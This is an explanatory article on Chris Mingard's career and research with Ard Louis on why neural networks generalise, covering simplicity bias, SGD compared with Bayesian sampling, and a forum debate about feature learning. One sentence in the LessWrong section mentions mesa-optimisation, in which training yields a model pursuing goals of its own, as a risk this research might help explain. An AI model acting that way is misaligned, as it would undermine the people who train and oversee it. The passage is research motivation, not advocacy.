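# Chris Mingard: career and research on why neural networks generalise

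## Mingard's career and the question he studied

Chris Mingard is a machine-learning researcher who trained as a physicist at the University of Oxford. He studies why artificial neural networks, which have enough adjustable parameters to fit almost any data, usually make good predictions on data outside their training set. With the Oxford physicist Ard Louis and others, he has argued that most of the explanation is a bias towards simple functions that networks have before training starts. A large network with randomly set parameters is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. Ordinary training then tends to end at a simple function that fits the data, and simple functions often suit real problems. The argument led to a debate on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers discuss technical work.

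### Education and career

Mingard took a BA in physics at Oxford between October 2016 and June 2019, with first-class honours, and stayed for a master's in mathematical and theoretical physics, which he finished with distinction in June 2020. These dates come from his CV, which he wrote in the first half of 2023. Hertford College gave him bursaries for undergraduate research in 2018 and 2019. He used one to look for biases in simple reinforcement-learning systems, which are programs that learn by trial and reward. Another project the college funded became his first paper, in 2019. His master's dissertation became his second, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2021.

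He began a doctorate under Louis in October 2020 on an iCASE grant, through which Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and IBM jointly supported him. According to his CV, the doctorate covered generalisation and the use of neural networks to study self-assembly. He built a graph neural network, which takes a web of linked items as input, to predict how DNA origami (DNA that folds into a designed shape) assembles as it cools. His thesis has no chapter on the self-assembly work.

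From August to December 2022 Mingard was a research scientist intern at Meta in London, where he worked with the AI Integrity team on training very large graph neural networks more efficiently. His CV also lists an internship at G-Research, a quantitative research firm in London, for June to September 2023, but only as "expected". Neither the acknowledgements in his thesis nor the affiliations on his later papers confirm that internship or indicate a post after his doctorate. The University of Oxford Department of Physics still lists him as a graduate student on its page *Christopher Mingard*.

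Mingard's thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, is dated October 2025, two years after the end date on his CV. The degree is in theoretical chemistry, though Louis works in theoretical physics. The Oxford archive lists D. Teney and A. Constantin as the examiners and 3 May 2026 as the deposit date.

### Collaborators

Louis gave Mingard a machine-learning project in the second year of his degree and supervised him from then on. Louis had earlier worked on evolution, where some physical forms correspond to far more genetic sequences than others, so populations find them more easily. The argument about neural networks is much the same, with parameters in place of genes.

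Mingard credits Guillermo Valle-Pérez, another member of Louis's group, with introducing him to machine learning. Valle-Pérez was lead author on *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018), the paper Mingard's own work starts from. He and Mingard later built the code for their large comparisons of real networks with a mathematical idealisation of them. In the acknowledgements, Mingard also thanks "Vlad and Joar" for steering him from physics toward computer science. These are presumably Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, his co-authors on the 2019 paper. Skalse also worked on the 2021 paper.

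Mingard and Henry Rees shared the work on the theory and experiments for a 2023 paper on Occam's razor. Yoonsoo Nam led much of the group's research on how networks change internally as they train. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024), Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, including Mingard, proposed a way to measure that change without using accuracy.

### Why fitting the data is not enough

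A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed non-linear rule to the sum. The weights and a few similar constants are the network's parameters. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random parameters, measures the error on a small batch of labelled examples, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats with another batch.

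Low error on the training examples is of little use unless the model also generalises, meaning that it is accurate on data outside the training set. Classical learning theory ties generalisation to capacity, the range of functions that a model can fit. Mingard illustrates this with five points on a graph. A polynomial with two parameters is too simple to follow them, one with five captures the trend, and one with 50 overfits, passing through the points along a needlessly complicated curve. By that reasoning, a neural network with about 4,000 parameters should also overfit, but it drew a smooth curve through the points in all five runs. The same network was able to fit more complicated functions, since it fitted a much more complex curve through all the points when Mingard added some that did not follow the trend.

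That network is overparameterised, meaning it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. The image classifiers that theorists were trying to explain in the 2010s were overparameterised too. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that this was a problem for the classical account. They gave random labels to the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the networks did not take much longer to fit these than the real labels. Random labels teach a network nothing that helps it classify new pictures, so the same architecture and training method can produce a function that is useless on new pictures as well as a good one. Zhang and colleagues also found that networks could generalise well without the usual precautions against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

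The universal approximation theorems, which textbooks sometimes cite, restate the problem of why neural networks generalise but do not solve it. They prove that neural networks can approximate arbitrary functions, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that even histograms can do this.

The missing piece is an inductive bias, which makes a learner favour some of the functions that fit the training data over others. Many researchers looked for it in SGD. Valle-Pérez and colleagues doubted that SGD was the main source, because other groups had found that plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, came within a few per cent of SGD, and that networks trained without gradients also generalised. Other researchers pointed to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to its parameters barely affect the error, and flat solutions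 tend to generalise better. Lei Wu, Zhanxing Zhu and colleagues had conjectured in 2017 that good solutions also occupy much larger regions of parameter space than bad ones, which would make them easier to find. Valle-Pérez and colleagues accepted much of this but wanted to know why the regions should differ so much in size.

### A network with two inputs

A very small network illustrates these regions. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two parameters, w₁ and w₂. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. There are four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), so a list of four outputs describes everything the network does. In this literature, the function f means this full assignment of outputs to inputs, regardless of which parameters produce it. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (3, 0.2) produce the same function because both give the list 0111,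 which is the logical operation OR.

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. Here, each pair of weights is a point on a plane, and three lines through the origin (where w₁, w₂ or their sum is zero) cut the plane into six wedges, one for each function the network can compute. If both weights are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, all directions are equally likely, so the probability of each function is the angle of its wedge divided by 360 degrees. The probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes a function f is called the prior, P(f).

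Suppose the training set S has one example, the input 10 with the label 1. Three of the six functions fit it. If we draw parameters at random and discard those that do not fit S, the remaining functions follow the Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S). OR had twice the prior probability of either of the others, so it has half the posterior probability and they have a quarter each. If the correct function is OR, then OR gets both unseen inputs, 01 and 11, right, while the other two functions get one and none right. Since all three fit S, how well this network generalises depends entirely on how probability is divided among them.

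In practice, people train networks with an optimiser such as SGD, not by discarding random draws. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that training with SGD from a random start ends at f, and it can differ from the posterior. Suppose SGD moves in tiny steps and stops once the example comes out right. Half of the random starts already fit the example. In the other half, w₁ is negative, and training raises it to just above zero. Training doesn't change w₂, because the second input is 0 and so w₂ has no effect on the error. Those runs end at OR if w₂ was positive and at 0010 if it was negative.

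| Function | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | P(f) | P_B(f\|S) | P_SGD(f\|S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0000 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0111 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copy the first input | 0011 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| First but not second | 0010 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Copy the second input | 0101 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second but not first | 0100 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The posterior and the SGD column agree only on OR. In his 2021 paper, Mingard tested how closely they agree in networks of a realistic size.

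### Simplicity as the length of a program

The two-input network shows that functions can have unequal shares of parameter space, but its lists of outputs are too short to show a simplicity bias, which is an inductive bias towards functions with short descriptions. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A string of 128 zeros is easy to describe, but most strings have no description much shorter than the string itself.

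Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), makes this exact. It is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and the choice of programming language changes it by no more than a constant. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so experimenters use a stand-in, most often Lempel-Ziv complexity, a computable measure of how well a string compresses.

An old theorem by Leonid Levin connects complexity with probability. If the bits of a computer program are chosen by coin flips, any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so outputs that short programs can produce turn up often. Levin proved that the probability of an output f is 2^−K(f), up to a constant factor, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that produces f. This distribution is the prior in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer can carry out in full.

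A neural network with random weights is not a computer running random programs. But Kamal Dingle, Chico Camargo and Louis had derived a weaker relation in 2018 that applies to many ordinary input-output maps, and had found that it described such unrelated cases as the folding of RNA and a model for pricing financial options. Applied to the parameter-function map, it reads

P(f) ≲ 2^−(aK(f) + b)

where a computable approximation takes the place of K(f). The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

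The relation holds only under certain conditions. The map must be simple compared with its outputs, it must be non-linear, and many inputs must lead to the same output. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that neural networks meet these conditions. A short procedure can describe the whole map (read the parameters, put them into the architecture, evaluate every input), and its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, n, whereas a typical function takes 2^n bits to write down. The map should also not mainly produce strings that look random but are not, and they understood this condition least.

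### What the 2018 experiments found

Valle-Pérez and colleagues were explicit that the theory describes what form a bias will take if one exists, but does not prove that maps meeting its conditions are biased. To check whether neural networks are biased, they took a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output, sampled up to ten billion settings of its parameters, and counted how often each function appeared.

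Some functions appeared many times in the ten billion draws, whereas if all 2^128 functions had been equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. Probability fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank, a pattern called Zipf's law, which Mingard studied again in his doctorate. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution hardly changed the curve of probability against rank. If the pattern holds for all the functions, which no sample could check, the probabilities of the most and least likely differ by about 39 orders of magnitude. Every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. When the researchers trained the network on part of the inputs, its error on the rest rose with the complexity of the target function.

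Counting how often each function appears doesn't work for larger networks, because any single function is too rare to appear twice. For these networks, the group used the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), which exactly describes a randomly initialised network in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution that one can calculate from the architecture and use to estimate the probability of a whole set of labels. For a four-layer image network and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the more probable labellings were again simpler, this time measured by how many images lie close to a change of label.

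*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, shows that in the infinite-width limit, the weights of a two-layer network under the usual scaling keep their initial distribution however much data there is. Such a network does no feature learning, meaning that its layers' internal representations of the data do not change during training. Real networks do learn features, and how much this matters became one of the main disputes about Mingard's work.

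### From the prior to generalisation

A biased prior is useful only if it says something about error on new data. For this Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes theorem, one of a family of results that limit a learner's error in terms of its prior. Let P(S) be the total prior probability of all the functions that fit a training set of m examples. In the two-input network it was 1/2. If one picks a function at random from the posterior, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set its expected error ε satisfies

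−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The theorem separates real labels from random ones. With 10,000 examples in two classes and a confidence of 95%, a prior spread evenly over all possible labellings makes P(S) 2^−10,000, and the theorem allows an error of about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Even a prior probability of 2^−1,000 for the true labels lowers the limit to about 7%. On real image sets, the group's limits were fairly tight and rose and fell with the actual error.

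The theorem depends only on P(S), not on K(f). The simplicity bound gives a reason to expect P(S) to be large when the labels follow a simple rule. But the bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so it rules out complex functions with high probability while allowing simple functions with low probability. Even so, functions drawn at random usually have probabilities close to the limit.

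It also applies to each function individually. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so together they can have a probability of up to about 2^((1 − a)K − b). If a is 1, the growing number of functions offsets their falling individual probability, and no level of complexity dominates. If a is below 1, complex functions can be more probable in total because there are so many of them, even though each is less likely than any simple one. In his thesis, Mingard uses this to distinguish networks that generalise well from those that do not.

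The bound also doesn't show that the world is simple. Valle-Pérez and colleagues thought there were good reasons to expect structure in real problems, and they noted that their network did badly on complex targets, as the theory predicts. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of that method, goes further, arguing that every learner needs restrictive assumptions, so identifying this assumption is only a starting point for an explanation.

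The weakest part of the 2018 argument was its assumption about stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The simplicity bound applies to random parameters, and the PAC-Bayes limit applies to random parameters that happen to fit the data. To apply either to a trained network, the group had to assume that "Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly." They called this assumption informal and offered some evidence for it, but it was not properly tested until the work that Mingard was about to begin.

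## The first two papers, 2018 to 2021

The 2018 argument lacked a proof that any network must be biased towards simple functions, and its assumption about SGD was untested. Mingard's first two papers addressed these gaps.

### A theorem about the perceptron

In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), Mingard, Skalse and colleagues studied the perceptron, a neural network with a single unit. The two-input network described earlier is a perceptron with n = 2 binary inputs. Many perceptrons also add a constant, called the threshold term, to the weighted sum of their inputs, but the paper's main theorem is about perceptrons without this term.

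Let t be the number of inputs, out of the 2^n possible ones, that the perceptron classifies as 1. Suppose the weights come from a distribution that stays the same if any weight changes sign, such as independent bell curves centred on zero. Theorem 4.1 of the paper then gives

P(t) = 2^−n for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

The perceptron cannot output 1 for all 2^n inputs, because an input of all zeros gives a total of zero and so an output of 0. When n is 7, a random perceptron is as likely to output 1 for none of the 128 possible inputs as for 64 of them. For a function picked uniformly at random from all 2^128, the chance of outputting 1 for exactly 64 inputs is about 7%, and the chance of outputting 1 for none is 2^−128.

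In the proof, the weights are drawn in two stages, first their sizes and then their signs. Let A be the set of positions with positive weights, and let s(A) be the sum of the sizes of those weights. An input equals 1 at some set X of positions. Its total is the sum of the weight sizes at positions in both X and A, minus the sum at positions in X but not in A.

Each X determines a set Y, made up of the members of A that are not in X and the members of X that are not in A. The sum s(Y) equals s(A) minus the input's total, so the total is positive exactly when s(Y) is smaller than s(A). Each X gives a different Y, and every possible set arises this way. So t is the number of sets whose sum is smaller than s(A), which is the rank of s(A) among all 2^n sums, counting from zero. Ties have probability zero, so going through all 2^n sign patterns gives every rank once. Since the patterns are equally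 likely, each value of t has probability 2^−n.

With two inputs and weights of sizes 3 and 1, the four sign patterns work out as follows.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Inputs classified as 1 | t | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −1) | none | 0 | Always 0 |
| (−3, 1) | 01 | 1 | Second but not first |
| (3, −1) | 10, 11 | 2 | Copy the first input |
| (3, 1) | 01, 10, 11 | 3 | OR |

If the second weight is larger, "always 0" and OR stay the same, but the function with t = 1 becomes "first but not second" and the one with t = 2 becomes "copy the second input". When both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve, each is larger half the time. "Always 0" and OR therefore have probability 1/4 each and the other four functions 1/8 each, the same probabilities that the angles of the wedges gave.

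### What the theorem explains

Every value of t has the same total probability, but far fewer functions share it at the extremes. Only one function, "always 0", has t = 0, and a perceptron can compute only n functions with t = 1. With five inputs, Mingard and colleagues found 370 functions with t = 16, near the middle of the range, so on average each has 1/370 of the probability of "always 0".

They described this as a bias towards low entropy. If p is the fraction of inputs that a function maps to 1, its entropy is

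H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when all the outputs are the same and 1 when they split evenly. A function with very unequal outputs is also fairly simple, because one can describe it by listing the few exceptions. As a logical formula, the list needs at most n × min(t, 2^n − t) − 1 uses of AND and OR. Unlike the simplicity bound, this argument proves that a bias exists.

In his blog post *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, Mingard called the favoured functions "low-entropy (and thus simple)". Simple functions can also have high entropy, though. For example, a function that copies one of its inputs is about as simple as a function can be, but half its outputs are 1, so its entropy is maximal. The theorem gives no reason to expect this function more often than any other whose outputs are half 1s.

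With five inputs and weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, a function that copies one input has a probability of 1/3,840, about three times the average for t = 16. With bell-curve weights, it is about ten times the average. So there is a further bias towards simplicity among functions with the same t, and unlike the theorem, it depends on the shape of the weight distribution. Each function occupies a region of weight space with flat boundaries, and the group conjectured that this bias arises because complex functions need more complicated boundaries, which probably leave less room inside.

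The theorem also depends on how the inputs are coded. If they use −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, every input has an opposite that gets the opposite label, so t is always exactly half and the entropy bias disappears. Adding a threshold term or hidden layers restores the entropy bias, and the group treated its absence as a quirk of the perceptron's symmetry.

They proved a weaker result for deeper networks, in the limit of infinitely wide layers. These networks used ReLUs, units that pass on positive totals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Without a threshold term, each extra layer of ReLUs lowers the average entropy or leaves it unchanged, because it makes the network's internal representations of any two inputs more alike. A very deep network of this kind almost always computes a constant function.

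That is too much bias to be useful, and a preference for unequal outputs would not by itself help a network separate two equally common classes. The group suggested that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, might help on balanced data by making high-entropy functions more likely. The theorem shows that a simplicity bias can arise from architecture alone, but this bias is not obviously the one that makes image classifiers work.

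### Estimating two probabilities

An appendix to the perceptron paper contains an early test of SGD. The researchers used SGD to train a small network on 32 of the 128 possible settings of seven binary inputs. They also drew random parameters until the network fitted the same 32 examples, and compared the functions the two methods produced. Most functions had similar probabilities under both methods. The group acknowledged that this might be controversial.

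In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Mingard notes that the examiners highly commended the dissertation version.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 1.85 million parameters, and the training set had 10,000 images. To estimate P_SGD(f|S), they drew random starting parameters and trained the network with SGD, stopping after the first complete pass through the data that left it classifying every training image correctly. They then recorded its labels for 100 test images as a string of zeros and ones. All the trained networks gave the training images the same labels, so this string was enough to distinguish one function from another. The researchers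 repeated this a million times, with new random parameters each time, and took the share of runs that produced a given string as its probability.

The Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S) was harder to estimate. Random parameters would practically never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers turned to the NNGP, as in 2018. Let K be the covariance matrix of its outputs on the training and test images before training. If y lists the training labels, coded as −1 and 1, then the outputs on the test images E, given the training images S, are again Gaussian with

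mean = K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K_EE − K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ K_SE

Here K_ES holds the covariances between test and training images, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is a small allowance for error, which the group set to 0.002. They drew a million sets of 100 outputs from this distribution, turned positive numbers into 1 and the rest into 0, and counted the resulting strings.

This differs slightly from keeping every network that fits the training set, because the formula requires outputs close to −1 or 1, not just outputs with the correct sign. The researchers believed the difference was small. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the SGD networks to reduce the squared distance from −1 and 1, although most people train classifiers with cross-entropy, a different measure of error.

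### How closely they matched

There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to sort 100 images into two classes. If all of them had been equally likely, a repeat would have been unlikely in either sample. Instead, the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method. Mingard and colleagues found 913 functions in both samples, and these functions accounted for 97.70% of P_SGD and 99.96% of P_B. The two estimates of a function's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten. On average, the SGD networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images and the NNGP 1.61%.

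Much of this agreement comes from a few difficult images. The chance of a mistake varied by orders of magnitude between test images, and mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so the group could predict the probability of a function quite accurately by multiplying the chances for individual images. The same images tended to be hard for both SGD and the NNGP, which almost automatically gives hundreds of functions similar probabilities under both. The match is real, but it is much weaker evidence than 913 independent confirmations would be.

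The samples also contained only functions with few errors. To study the rest, the researchers generated labellings with 0 to 100 errors and estimated their posterior probabilities, which fell roughly exponentially as the number of errors grew. More than half of all labellings have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about 10^−23 per cent have three or fewer, so accurate functions must have vastly higher posterior probabilities to outweigh the number of inaccurate ones. The researchers conjectured that SGD follows the same curve, but they could not check this because functions with many errors never appeared in their runs.

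They also tried other kinds of data and network. For example, they used an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, on film reviews, and another network to classify radar signals from the ionosphere. Adam and Adadelta are variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each parameter. All the results in this table use squared error.

| Task and optimiser | Training / test examples | Mean error, trained networks | Mean error, NNGP | Shared functions' part of P_SGD (or its variant) | Shared functions' part of P_B |
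|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 10,000 / 100 | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 45,000 / 50 | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 301 / 50 | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| MNIST with 20% of training labels randomised, SGD | 10,000 / 50 | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The match was looser outside MNIST. The film-review comparison used only 2,200 trained networks, and a sample that small will miss many functions by chance. On the ionosphere data, the NNGP gave more than half its probability to functions that Adam did not reach in the group's runs.

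On MNIST, ten million samples from the neural tangent kernel (NTK) missed functions that made up about a third of P_SGD. This surprised the researchers. The NTK is a mathematical description of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps, so they might have expected it to resemble SGD more closely than the NNGP, which involves no training. They suspected the infinitely small steps were the cause but had no firm explanation.

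### The argument from basin volume

SGD adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error, and it is not obvious why this should give similar results to random sampling. Mingard and colleagues explained the match with an informal argument about volumes. The posterior probability of a function is proportional to the volume of parameter space that produces it, weighted by how likely those parameters are at initialisation. Its probability under SGD depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends at that function. A function with a very large volume should usually have a large basin too.

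The argument depends on how much the volumes vary. If one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, SGD would have to favour the smaller one by a factor of 10^20 to make them equally likely. If the volumes are similar, even a mild preference can determine which one SGD finds more often. In the two-input network, for example, "copy the first input" and "first but not second" had the same posterior probability, but SGD reached the second function three times as often.

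Other researchers had argued from physics that gradient descent with added noise eventually samples from the posterior. The group was cautious about this because the result can require extremely long training, and they stopped training most networks as soon as the networks fitted the data. They preferred a comparison with Louis's work on evolution, in which RNA populations tend to reach the most common shapes first, long before equilibrium.

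The volume argument also implies that the match should fail when some of the training labels are randomised, because this weakens the posterior's bias towards accurate functions and should make the optimiser matter more. When the group randomised 20% of the MNIST labels, the functions common to both samples still held 99.3% of P_B but only 24.3% of P_SGD. SGD found almost all the functions that were probable under the posterior, but about three-quarters of its runs ended at functions absent from the NNGP sample. Some of that drop may come from sampling, since the SGD runs were now spread over many rare functions, but sampling does not explain why SGD's mean error was more than twice that of the NNGP.

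Training on less data had a similar effect. With 1,000 images instead of 10,000, functions in the NNGP sample accounted for only about 40% of runs with Adagrad, another variant of SGD.

### Batch size, learning rate and choice of optimiser

The researchers called the remaining differences between SGD and the posterior "second order", meaning small on a scale where probabilities vary by many powers of ten. They could still matter in practice. With Adam and cross-entropy, the mean error on MNIST rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate (the size of each step) lowered the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had nearly the same probabilities as with batches of 128.

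These effects followed no simple rule. With squared error, larger batches gave better results instead of worse ones. The choice of optimiser mattered about as much as batch size. With batches of 128 and cross-entropy loss, the mean error was 1.02% for RMSprop and 2.63% for Adagrad.

Mingard and colleagues therefore separated why overparameterised networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better. Guessing would give an error of about 50%, and every optimiser they tried on the unaltered MNIST labels gave a far lower error. They attributed most of this improvement to the prior, and the difference between 1% and 3% error to the optimiser. On that reading, a finding that SGD settings matter a great deal in practice would not contradict the paper.

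### Limits of the experiments

All the tasks had only two classes, and no test set had more than 100 examples. Larger test sets quickly become impractical because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed, so a million runs would become a million million. Most experiments used one fixed training set and test set, although the group checked that a different set of test images gave similar results.

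The experiments with cross-entropy, the more usual choice for classification, needed an extra approximation that tends to make posterior probabilities too small. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the estimates by a constant, which was 3.59 for MNIST but about 115,000 for the film reviews. Those comparisons are better evidence of how the functions rank in probability than of the actual probabilities.

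The group also chose wide layers so that the networks would stay close to the NNGP. Only one check avoided the NNGP. It used the small network from 2018, for which the group could draw ten billion random parameter settings and keep those that fitted the training data. SGD and random sampling again gave similar probabilities, except that SGD with cross-entropy loss reached the most likely functions about twice as often as random sampling did. Among networks of a realistic size, the group had evidence only for wide ones, where feature learning might be weaker than in the networks used in practice.

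## The LessWrong debate and the work on feature learning, 2020 to 2025

### How the work reached alignment researchers

Mingard explained his experiments on SGD to a wider audience in a blog post, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*. He repeated the paper's conclusion that generalisation comes mainly from the prior and not from the optimiser. He estimated that posterior probabilities on MNIST ranged over about 200 orders of magnitude, far too much for a mild bias in SGD to offset. He thought the optimiser might matter more in networks of tanh units (a smooth alternative to ReLUs) in the "chaotic" regime, where large initial weights make small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, but he had not tested this case much.

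Skalse recommended the blog post to readers of the Alignment Forum in late 2020. He thought it quite plausible that a future AI with general abilities would include neural networks or something similar. Researchers would then need to predict how networks behave in new situations, and he saw inductive bias as the key to this. He expected it to help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, and the risk of mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that pursues goals of its own.

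A second forum post, *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, followed in May 2021. Its author complained that much machine-learning research produces tricks for raising scores on particular datasets. Mingard's work helped explain how the systems function, and the author thought people must understand this before they can align them. Neither post proposed a specific way to use these results to make a system safer. Mingard answered critics under the second post, but only on technical points, and he does not appear to have made any public statement about AI risk or governance.

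Many readers accepted the claim about SGD more easily than the claim about simplicity. One commenter first objected that Mingard's plots showed too much scatter to rule out a large contribution from SGD, but after hearing from Mingard and reading the full paper, agreed that the prior supplied the vast majority of the bias. Rohin Shah, who ran a newsletter on alignment research, also found the SGD paper persuasive. He pointed out, though, that the match could not be exact, because random sampling would not produce double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows. He also disliked the blog post's title, which forum posts of the time give without the word "almost".

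### Which functions are simple

According to the May 2021 post, functions with low Kolmogorov complexity fill larger volumes of parameter space. A commenter named John called this "extremely misleading". Kolmogorov complexity accounts for every pattern a program could exploit, whereas the measures in Mingard's experiments detect only some. This difference affects what one should expect a network to learn. For example, a short program can repeat the same step thousands of times, but a network with a fixed number of layers may have no compact way to do so.

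Mingard agreed completely and said he should have explained this in his blog. He had brought in Kolmogorov complexity only because of Levin's theorem. He noted that the predicted relation between probability and complexity seemed to hold for several measures.

Another critic objected that these measures treat inputs as strings of bits and ignore the distances between them, while real inputs such as photographs vary continuously. Skalse replied that most complexity measures give roughly similar rankings, and that estimating probabilities by sampling requires a finite set of functions. The critic answered that measures may give similar results for one object and still give different results once someone translates it into another kind of object. This criticism is fair for the experiments with seven binary inputs, but it applies less to the 2018 experiment on CIFAR-10, which measured complexity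 by counting images close to a change of label and so did depend on distance.

The commenter interstice pointed out that simple functions can still have small volumes, so the simplicity bias holds in only one direction. Solomonoff induction, by contrast, gives every simple function a high prior, so it can learn any pattern that a short program describes. Mingard agreed that his evidence showed only that functions with large volumes are simple, and said that his papers had never claimed the reverse.

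Skalse's example was the identity function, which copies a string of bits from input to output. A very short program can do this, but a fully connected network trained only on odd numbers does not learn to copy even ones. Odd binary numbers all end in 1, so the network never sees a final 0 during training, and it has no simple way to represent the rule that each output equals the matching input. Mingard expected such exceptions to be rare. He added that if optimisers find functions roughly in proportion to their volume, the identity function's small volume would explain why networks struggle to learn it.

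In the same discussion, a reader called drocta considered a perceptron with two inputs and a threshold term, with all three parameters drawn uniformly from a cube. drocta calculated that it has a 13/48 chance of outputting 1 for every input, but only a 1/48 chance of computing AND. Mingard pointed to his perceptron theorem for the general case, though he called the bias it proves "fairly trivial".

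Forum posts on the shape of solutions in parameter space and on inductive bias linked to the May 2021 explanation in 2021 and 2022, and a comment linked to it in January 2026. One writer argued in a later note that if trained networks do tend to find simple functions, Mingard's SGD result supports the conclusion that the architecture is responsible, not the optimiser. The writer left open whether networks do tend to find simple functions.

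### The argument over feature learning

The longest exchange was about harder problems. Mingard had estimated the posterior with the NNGP, which does not learn features, and interstice expected the match to fail on tasks where learned features matter.

Mingard replied that he had used the NNGP only to measure the volume of each function near the starting parameters, so its inability to learn features was irrelevant. He then compared two ways of sampling networks that fit the training set. The first draws all of a network's parameters at random and keeps the networks that fit. The second draws every layer except the last, freezes those layers, and then draws the last layer at random, discarding any frozen layers that make a fit impossible. Mingard argued that both procedures give the same distribution over functions, whatever the width of the network. If SGD also samples functions in proportion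 to their volume, then training every layer should generalise no better than training only the last.

Mingard argued that people train every layer in practice because most networks are too narrow to work with random early layers. In a network barely wide enough to represent the target function, random early layers destroy information that the last layer needs. A very wide network has so many random features that some combination of them will fit the function. An image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has about 200,000 input values, while the layers of ResNet18, a standard image network, are at least 100 times narrower. On this view, feature learning lets a narrow network express the target function but does not itself improve the inductive bias.

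Mingard called this a conjecture, although he thought it was the most natural conclusion from what was known. He said he would accept it only after a rigorous comparison between SGD and random sampling in finite-width networks.

The frozen-layer step has a gap at finite width. Suppose one in ten random last layers fits the data with early layers A, and one in 1,000 does with early layers B. If whole networks are drawn at random and only those that fit the data are kept, A will appear 100 times as often as B. But if the early layers are drawn once and frozen, and last layers are redrawn until the network fits, A and B will appear equally often. The two procedures agree in an infinitely wide network, where every random set of early layers is equally good. In a narrower network, sampling whole networks favours early layers that suit the data, which is a form of feature learning.

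In reply, interstice gave the example of a network trained with SGD, which can develop a single unit that responds to cars and then needs only a few such units to fit its data. An NNGP would have to imitate this unit with a huge combination of random features that happens to give the right answers on the training images. In interstice's view, that combination would probably generalise worse, though this too was admittedly partly conjecture. Greg Yang, a theorist whose work Mingard also admired, had shown that SGD can learn features even in an infinitely wide network if the parameters are scaled suitably. To interstice, this suggested that SGD and random sampling work by different mechanisms.

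Mingard expected car detectors to appear in narrow networks under random sampling too. He also suspected that the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network might change under random sampling without affecting the distribution of outputs. Later in the exchange, interstice found a paper showing that, at infinite width, the data change the distribution of weights only in the last layer. This contradicted Mingard's suspicion but did not answer the question for the finite networks that people use.

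Another participant, who described a paper by Valle-Pérez and Louis as his own work, knew of no evidence that trained networks consistently beat equivalent NNGPs by a large margin. He also thought the problems researchers had tried were too small to justify much confidence.

### Where the match broke down

Mingard's thesis includes further comparisons between trained networks and the NNGP that he had not published elsewhere. In most of the earlier experiments, the optimiser had found high-probability functions slightly more often than their posterior probabilities predicted. He then tested a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, on a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

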